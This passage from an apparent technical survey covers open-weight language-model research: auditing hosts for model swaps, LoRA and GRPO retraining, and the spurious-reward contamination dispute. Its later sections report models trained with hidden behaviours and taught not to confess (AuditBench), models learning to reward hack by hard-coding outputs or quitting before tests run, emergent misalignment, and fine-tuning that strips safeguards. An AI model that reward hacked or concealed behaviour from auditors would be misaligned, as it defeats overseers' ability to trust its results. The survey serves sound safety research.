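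Access to the weights allows another solution, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies describes in *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each reply from the host. A token's surprise is −ln p, the same quantity as the training loss. For each position t, let sₜ be the surprise of the token that appeared, Hₜ the average surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² the variance. The score of a reply is

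z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

In the example with "Paris", "a" and "located", the expected surprise is 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.81. "Located" has a surprise of 4.07, which gives it a score of 4.7.

Changing the temperature or adding a system prompt tends to shift the scores of all a host's replies together, but if the host secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, a few replies score very high. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the replies that still score above 3. To decide what count should trigger an alarm, the auditor runs the model locally with 16 to 19 sets of legitimate settings.

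The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 hosted copies of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B that the team considered honest. The team relied on documentation and a short test to judge this, so it could have missed a host that hid its substitutions well. The team then simulated hosts that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 replies, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected replies from the previous Qwen release, taken from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, even with 400 replies. Users would probably also find older versions of a model the hardest substitutes to notice.

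Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested whether hosts serve the models they advertise. The test asks for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" and compares them with the typical answers of 94 models. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time. Parikh then tested 96 hosted copies of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, at a total cost of $7.20. All but four matched the advertised model. One host was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, which was confirmed by the name the model gave for itself and the token counts on the bill. Another appeared to have turned reasoning off, and two cases remained unexplained, including one on the developer's own API.

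But 22 of the 96 copies gave answers that differed measurably from those of other hosts offering the same model. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that all six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model differed from DeepSeek's official API on 12 fixed prompts. Neither study used locally run weights for comparison. Parikh compared copies with other hosted copies, which could share a fault, and Wu and colleagues had to trust DeepSeek's own service. Still, the studies are reasonably consistent, and they suggest that hosts rarely replace a model outright but commonly make smaller changes to precision, prompts or settings.

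The effects of the smaller changes are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues found little connection between how much a host's output differed from the official API's and its score on difficult science questions. For the host with the most erratic output, the success rate on programming tasks fell from 82.6% for the shortest quarter to 13.6% for the longest. But longer tasks are harder for every host, and the gap between this host and the others did not grow steadily with task length.

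When researchers run a safety test through a host, they can't tell from the results alone whether the model or the host's system caused them, a problem they also face with closed models. With an open-weight model, they can find out by repeating a sample of the test on downloaded weights.

### What the weights do not reveal

Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights sufficient for testing and comparing models, but only sometimes for explaining how they work. The most obvious thing missing is the training data. If a model answers a test question correctly, the weights rarely show whether it worked out the answer or had seen it in training. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the full account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

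Without the checkpoints that the developer discarded, outsiders also can't trace when an ability appeared. They see the result of only one training run. Another run on the same data, starting from different random weights, might not have produced the behaviour they are studying, and researchers need several such runs to find out.

A model's weights can show how it produces a behaviour without showing why it learned to. Suppose a sparse autoencoder reveals a feature that makes a model flatter its users. Web pages full of polite agreement, example conversations written by contractors, or a reward that favoured pleasing answers could each have produced much the same feature. To find out which was responsible, researchers would have to change the training and see whether the flattery disappears.

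## Retraining a model, including by reinforcement learning

Retraining a model takes much more than being able to run it. People with a free ChatGPT account can use a model but can't change its weights, and someone who has downloaded a model may have enough memory to run it but far too little to train it.

Training a model takes more memory than running it because the computer must hold not only the weights but also a gradient for every weight and the optimizer state, usually two running averages per weight. Training software often keeps these as 32-bit numbers, while 16 bits or fewer are enough for running. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Training it with four 32-bit numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) takes 512 gigabytes, not counting activations. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, training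 a whole model usually takes about ten times as many processors as running it.

### From prompts to reinforcement learning

People can change what a model does in several ways, and some need much more access and hardware than others.

| Method | What changes | What the user supplies | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Only the input | Instructions or examples | Runs the model |
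| Supervised fine-tuning | All the weights | Example answers | Computes gradients for all the weights |
| Low-rank adapter | A small addition to the weights | Example answers, or prompts and a reward | Computes gradients for the addition only |
| Reinforcement learning | All the weights, or an adapter | Prompts and a way to score answers | Generates many answers, then computes gradients from them |

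A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves each matrix of original weights W alone and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA.

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest possible size, B is one column of 4,096 numbers and A is one row of 4,096, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Training needs gradients and optimizer state only for those numbers, so it takes little more memory than running the model.

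Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B by RL on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 answers to each, and found that training a rank-1 adapter, a small correction to the weights, worked as well as training all the weights. The company attributes this to how little information rewards carry. If each answer's reward carries one bit, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits, and the adapter has about 3 million parameters to store them in. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token supplies information, adapters did worse than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

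Thinking Machines Lab sells adapter training, so it has a financial interest in this result. Models with equal scores can also differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. So a researcher studying how a developer's post-training changed a model's internals shouldn't assume that an adapter would change them in the same way.

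### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to train language models by RL. "Policy" is the RL term for the model in training, and "group relative" means that the method compares several answers to the same question. It works as follows:

1. Have the model write G answers to a question. Call them o₁ to o_G.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G. On a maths problem, a program can give 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else.
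3. Convert each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. For each token t of each answer, compute the ratio ρᵢₜ. This is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the answer.
5. Adjust the weights to increase J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βD. Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and "clip" moves any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of it. D measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.
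6. Write new answers with the updated weights and repeat.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

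At the start of an update, every ratio is 1, and GRPO closely resembles supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* puts both methods into one formula. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the probability of each example token with a strength of 1, while GRPO uses the advantage as the strength (plus a small term from the penalty). In the example, the model trains towards its own right answer with a strength of 1.73 and away from each wrong answer with a strength of 0.58. Every token in the right answer gets the same push, including any from a mistake the model later corrected.

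Clipping matters when the training program makes several updates from one batch of answers. For example, if a token in the right answer had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it and updates have raised this to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. With ε at 0.2, the clipped ratio is 1.2, and the smaller product is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. This product stays the same if the probability rises further, so its gradient is zero and the batch stops raising the token's probability. The gradient also becomes zero for a token in a wrong answer once its probability has fallen by more than a fifth. The original experiment made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

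*DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO mainly as a way to save memory. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three copies of the model for PPO and two for GRPO (the one in training and the reference copy). *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the drift penalty, so it doesn't need the reference copy either.

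### Why equal rewards teach nothing

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then provides no training signal about which answers are better, although it took as much computation to generate as any other group.

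Groups of answers to the same question are often all correct or all wrong. When a model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 66% of its groups of four contain only wrong answers. In one run in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), 60.7% of groups were all correct or all wrong, and the training program discarded them. That run used dynamic sampling, a remedy from *DAPO* (2025) that keeps generating answers until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model that succeeds with probability p needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers to produce at least one success and one failure. That is about 10 answers when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%.

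Reinforcement learning can make a model do reliably what it now does occasionally. If the model never succeeds at a task, generating more answers won't help, so someone who wants to teach it an entirely new skill has to start with example answers or easier problems.

### Three routes to retraining

A researcher can retrain a model on their own machines, through a hosted service for open-weight models, or through an interface that a closed model's provider offers. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is one such hosted service.

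| | Own machines | Tinker | OpenAI's RL interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any open-weight model | A changing list of open-weight models | o4-mini |
| Who writes the training code | The user | The user writes the loop, and Tinker runs the heavy parts | OpenAI |
| What the user can change | Every weight | An adapter | Prompts, scoring rule and a few settings |
| Who holds the result | The user | The user, after downloading it | OpenAI |

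Users who retrain a model on their **own machines** can see everything about the process, but they have to buy or rent the hardware and keep it working. Ettinger and colleagues extended the RL training of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think by 21 days on 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per processor-hour. The extra training raised the model's score by at least 5 points on AIME, a maths competition, and by more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

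Agents, which act through tools such as web search, also need an environment to practise in. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, describes a 4-billion-weight research agent whose training can involve about 10 million searches. Ai2 collected web pages in advance and served them from its own machines. This cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average time an attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8.

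**Tinker** is a training service that users call from their own programs. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four functions, which generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the state of training. The user writes the loop that connects them, on an ordinary computer, and chooses the data, the reward and the loss. A short program is enough to run GRPO as described above. The service trains only adapters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, but users can download the weights they have trained. They don't see or control the low-level software, and to study activations they have to run the trained model elsewhere.

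Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* shows what this cost in November 2026. Suppose a run uses 320,000 answers, as the one on Llama 3.1 8B did, and each is 1,000 tokens long. Excluding the prompts, generating the answers and training on them once would cost about $270 with gpt-oss-20b and about $18,000 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model in early December. A university group can therefore afford to do RL on the best open-weight model, though perhaps not many times. For small models, it may be cheaper to rent processors directly. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimated that Tinker charges roughly two to four times the price of the raw computing time, but the article appeared on the website of a company that sells computing time.

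Retraining also takes less expertise than it used to. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, describes a demonstration in which Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling 2 Small prepared the data, wrote the tests, compared training methods and fixed its own errors in 4 hours and 17 minutes, at a cost of $426. The fine-tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than the original's. Tinker began selling fine-tuning of Inkling 2 Small a week before the model's weights were due to be released, so users could retrain it before they could download it.

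Other companies host RL too. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced in February that customers could use it to train gpt-oss and Qwen models.

**OpenAI's interface** handles much more of the training and shows the customer much less of it. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer uploads prompts and sets up a grader, which can check for an exact text or have another model score the answer. OpenAI's system then samples answers, grades them and updates the weights. The customer can adjust some settings but not the algorithm, and can use the retrained model only through OpenAI. OpenAI also screens the training data automatically before training starts.

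OpenAI is closing this route. According to *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs. The guide offers RL only for o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled for retirement from its own API on 23 October 2026. If it kept to that date, its RL interface now has no model to train. Microsoft (2026) was also selling RL training of o4-mini in April. A fine-tuned model lasts no longer than its base model, so experiments on this route have the same versioning problem as other research on closed models, and they cost more.

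### Obstacles that remain with open weights

Nearly all of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different experts. At 16 bytes per weight, training all the weights would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Training an adapter instead avoids most of this memory use, but the original weights still have to fit in memory.

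Most RL systems use two programs, one to write answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they do the arithmetic in different orders and at different precision, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. GRPO then treats the answers as samples from the model it is updating, although they in effect came from a slightly different one. *FP8-RL* (2026) warns that this can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. Mixtures of experts are especially vulnerable, because the two programs may send a token to different experts. One fix is to record which experts were used to write the answers and use the same ones in training.

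The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the probability the training program assigns it, divided by the probability the generating program assigned it. A token with a probability of 0.40 in the training program and 0.50 in the generating program counts 0.8 times as much. Developers often cap this ratio so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the update. The correction is only partial because it adjusts for the choice of each token but not for the preceding text, which the generating program also produced.

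Some mismatches are bookkeeping errors. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples. The writing program may exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one, but report the probability that token had before the exclusion. The training program may also receive the answer as text and split it into different tokens from those the model produced.

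Removing the mismatch can make the trained model much more accurate. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) rewrote the low-level calculations so that both programs gave identical probabilities, then trained Qwen3-8B on school maths problems. The model reached 73% accuracy, compared with 60% under the usual setup. This was one model on one dataset, but the gap is big enough that researchers whose RL run fails should check their software before deciding that the model can't learn the task.

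Researchers who want to know what RL does to a model should also start from a base model, which hasn't had any RL. Base models are getting harder to find on hosted services. Tinker listed only two in November 2026, both from the Qwen family, after retiring several others in June along with all its Llama models. The retired models' weights are public, so researchers can still train them elsewhere. Even with a base model, the pretraining data may make it harder to tell what RL added. Thinking Machines Lab ran its main maths experiments on Llama for this reason, because Alibaba had pretrained recent Qwen models on data that improved their maths. On some Qwen models, even random rewards have raised maths scores. Olmo 3's RL-Zero line starts from a base model whose training data anyone can search.

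Some licences limit what researchers can do with a retrained model, including whether they can share its altered weights. Nobody else can repeat an analysis without those weights, so researchers should check the terms before they start.

### Models trained to have a known flaw

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model is sound or the auditor's methods are poor. Researchers can test the methods by deliberately training a flaw into a model and checking whether the methods find it.

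Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess when asked directly. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and others from demonstrations. An AI investigator then examined the models with different sets of tools. The best tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being examined.

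The models that had learned from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made audits harder still. The same auditing method can therefore look good or bad depending on how the researchers planted the flaw, and a high score on planted flaws may not carry over to real ones, which nobody trained into the model on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure the effect of the training method because they were able to retrain the models in different ways. They released the models so that others can test new auditing methods on them, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had done in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* with a copy of the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective auditing game.

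### How reward hacking arises

Retraining also lets researchers watch a flaw such as reward hacking develop. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by making a faulty program pass its tests. Under GRPO, a wrong answer that passes gets the same advantage as a right one.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured the consequences of this. The experiment took a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, for a total of only 320 answers. The share of test answers that the automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats went the same way. With a second starting model, fine-tuned on a different mixture of examples, the share of correct answers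 fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

Someone who saw only the reward would have thought training was going very well. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before RL began, so the experiment shows how fast reward hacking can grow once a model has started doing it, but provides little evidence about how a model first discovers it.

Other experiments test whether learning to hack makes a model worse in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Anthropic had reported it in a model trained on its own production coding tasks, which outsiders could not use. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. The models learned to hack consistently, but the wider misalignment appeared in only some runs. The team published its code, data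 and checkpoints, so others can investigate why the runs differed.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could learn to reward hack without becoming worse in other ways if it was first taught that hacking is compatible with being well-behaved. It fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting this belief, then trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass the tests by quitting before they ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. A control model trained on a version with these loopholes closed. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

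The choice of model affects such results. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to produce hacking by RL (*Investigating reward hacking*). The group suspects that Qwen 3 models, which it had used, tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In supervised experiments, gpt-oss models carried it over much more readily. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), gpt-oss-20b learned to hack when exposed to coding tasks with loopholes, even though it had first been trained to have a good character. A finding about reward hacking on one family of open-weight models should be repeated on another before anyone applies it to closed models.

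### Estimating a model's highest capability

A model may fail a test of an ability it has, either because it refuses or because it needs a little training to show the ability. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats ordinary test results as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and says developers should fine-tune a model adversarially before they release its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to remove its safeguards.

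Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model and tried to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by RL, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results with those of other models.

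Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls "High" risk in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached "High". Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

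This is much better evidence than a list of refusals, but it gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. Someone with better data or a later training method might get more out of the same weights, which will still be available. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome and did not release the adversarially trained versions. Outsiders can still check the conclusion by running their own version of the experiment on gpt-oss. They have no comparable way to check a claim about a closed model's highest capability. Even while OpenAI's fine-tuning interface was open to everyone, the company screened training data for safety, presumably to block tasks such as those about creating biological threats.

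## How undisclosed training data misleads retraining experiments

Someone who retrains an open-weight model controls the new training but usually knows little about the original training. In 2025 this led to a long dispute over an experiment in which reinforcement learning made a model much better at maths even though its rewards were random.

### The spurious-reward experiment

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before training. The runs differed only in the rule for rewarding an answer, except that the run rewarding wrong answers used just the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

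| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| it matched the model's most common answer, on problems where that was wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when trained on wrong answers, but Llama 3 models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell with wrong or random rewards. OLMo 2 7B improved significantly only with correct rewards.

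Random rewards should have no effect on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a right answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it. This holds even when most of the rewarded answers are right, because most of the penalised answers are then right too.

Part of the gain may reflect a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, found an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt. But a low starting score doesn't explain why random rewards would move a model towards its better score.

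### Three explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Random rewards should help | They should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the test questions in pretraining | On questions from its training data | On new questions, even easy ones |
| RL brings out a skill the model already has | On any task it can often solve, including new ones | On tasks it rarely solves |
| Clipping in GRPO strengthens the model's existing habits | When those habits are good ones | With clipping turned off |

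These explanations are compatible. Clipping might make random rewards push the model in a consistent direction, and memorised answers or existing skills might explain why that raises the score.

### Did the model memorise the questions?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions, compared with Llama's 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's exact completions fell to zero.

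This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many MATH-500 questions in training, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. The answers often had long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, so the reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

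Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. (The formula also adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the right answer is 200 and the model outputs 200.5, the reward is about 0.75.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, eventually beating the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems and none on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

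Wu and colleagues concluded that memorisation was the main cause. But the new problems, which were long arithmetic, also differed in kind from those in MATH-500. Qwen may not have been very good at long arithmetic, in which case the existing-skill explanation also predicts that random rewards would fail.

Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised scores on the 2024 AIME maths competition by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, which came out after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This is consistent with the models having memorised the 2024 questions, though each year has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions.

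### Did RL bring out an existing skill?

Shao and colleagues had suggested that random rewards might bring out Qwen2.5-Math-7B's skill at using Python code to answer math problems. Before this training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

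Making Qwen start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same sentence cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening a habit helps only if the model is good at it. Qwen also kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar questions changed, which memorised answers can't explain. Python use doesn't fully explain the gains either, because Qwen improved just as much on MATH-500 when the team rewarded the chosen wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

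In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a different team, Wu, Wang and colleagues, looked for tasks that models could often solve but had not memorised. In one set of puzzles, the model had to apply a newly defined mathematical operation. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete any of the truncated questions word for word. Training with random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and the Llama Instruct version's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On logic and cipher puzzles, which both models found harder, random rewards slightly lowered the scores.

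This is the best evidence from 2025 that a model's score can rise without memorised test questions, though it is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Rewarding Llama only for the format of its answers raised its score by 8.4 points, almost as much as the 8.8 from random rewards, so the model may mostly have learned how to present an answer. For Qwen, the format reward added only 10.0 points, compared with 26.4 from random rewards. The truncated-question test can also miss some contamination, because a model could have trained on a reworded or translated version of a question and still be unable to complete the original word for word.

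### Did clipping create a signal?

Once training on a batch of answers has moved a token's probability by a set fraction, say 20%, GRPO's clipping cancels further pushes in that direction but still allows pushes back. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so a token that starts at 0.5 tends to stay between 0.4 and 0.6.

For a token that starts with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so on balance clipping raises the token's probability. Wu and colleagues use these numbers to argue that clipping strengthens memorised answers, because the model already gives their tokens high probabilities. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping strengthens habits such as writing code.

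When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, although some runs still improved by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that runs with the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

Chen and colleagues calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of a gain, because random rewards push the unclipped part in no particular direction on average, while a small but consistent correction can accumulate. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that a gain doesn't require it.

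Chen and colleagues instead emphasise the strength of the model. If n of G answers are right, replacing correct rewards with random ones reduces the right answers' total advantage by an average of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 if eight answers are right and 1.75 if fourteen are. The smaller loss helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve, because on average the right answers lose all the advantage that correct rewards would have given them.

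Random rewards also improved a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. The effect therefore isn't unique to Qwen, but memorisation could still explain it, because both the original Llama and R1 showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues gave clipping more prominence and warned that gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, describes the question as still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

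### Why nobody could check the data

Alibaba published the weights of these Qwen models but not their training data, so outsiders couldn't search the data for MATH-500 problems, count the copies or see whether they came with solutions in Python. If the copies did include Python solutions, the model could have learned both the answers and the habit of writing code from the same web pages, which would make two of the explanations hard to separate.

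Finding the questions in the training data wouldn't have proved that they caused the later gain. The direct test would be to train a second model without the questions and see whether random rewards still help, but that requires the original data and a lot of computing power.

Without the training data, researchers had to infer a model's training history from its behaviour, which can lead to circular reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B improved when trained with incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo 2 did not. It treated this pattern as initial evidence that Qwen3 was contaminated too, even though the dispute is about whether such gains indicate contamination.

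### Testing models with known data

Olmo 3 allows a cleaner test. For its RL-Zero experiments, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight base model directly by RL, on problems they had checked for overlap with its earlier training data. If random rewards improve this model on some benchmark, anyone can search its training data for the benchmark's questions. The overlap check may have missed reworded copies, but other researchers can run a better one on the same data.

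Researchers can also change the RL method, because Ai2 published the code. Its version of GRPO sets the upper clipping limit slightly further out than the lower one and does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. A researcher could start from the same base model, turn off clipping and see what changes. Ai2 found that training was much more stable when it replaced groups with identical rewards to keep every batch full. This stability makes it easier to tell a real effect from chance. In December 2025 Ai2 released new maths and coding versions from longer, steadier runs, which give other researchers a stronger baseline.

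*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of random rewards on two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which uses more selective data. In 16 pairs of runs, both checkpoints learned from the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The test used newly generated maths problems.

| Who wrote the saved answers | Average gain of earlier checkpoint (points) | Average gain of later checkpoint (points) |
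|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more in both cases, so something about the model itself must have caused the difference. Memorised test questions can't explain the gains, because the problems were new.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no question whose answer it could recall, which supports the idea that training brought out an existing skill. But results varied widely between runs, and identifying the best one requires knowing the right answers, so the averages in the table are a safer guide to what random rewards do.

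Mao and colleagues also complicate the claim that random rewards don't work on OLMo 2. That claim was based on tests of the finished base model on different problems. Mao and colleagues did not identify which of the selected data made the later checkpoint more responsive. Because Ai2 published that data, someone could repeat the training stage without the maths to test whether it was responsible.

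### Planting contamination on purpose

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, created contamination themselves so they could follow it through training. They took small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, and trained two copies of each on another 25 billion tokens. For one copy, they inserted the test questions from GSM8K (school maths) and MBPP (short Python programs) five times each into the first 2 billion tokens.

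The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but after the remaining training they were close to those of the clean models. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both kinds of model further, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO and none of the test questions. In nearly every case the contaminated model again scored higher than the clean one, by roughly 2 to 4 points. A contaminated base model can therefore score about the same as a clean one on a benchmark and still have an advantage that appears only after post-training.

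Supervised fine-tuning gave the contaminated models almost no advantage on related benchmarks that the team had not planted, so their higher scores on the planted ones overstated their ability. GRPO gave them an advantage on the related benchmarks too, which was smaller than on the planted ones but looked real, perhaps because the planted questions were good training material.

The individual gaps are small. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the study's own formula gives a margin of error of up to about 4 points, not counting differences between training runs. The pattern across models is more convincing than any one result. Kocyigit and Yildirim used only informative rewards, so they did not test whether random ones would bring back the planted questions.

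Even this study started from models with undisclosed training data. Its "clean" Qwen models were those not trained on the test questions during the experiment. If Alibaba's original data already contained those questions, the comparison may understate the effect of contamination.

### What retraining results can show

A training method can seem generally effective when its success depends on one model's undisclosed earlier training. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but rarely helped other model families.

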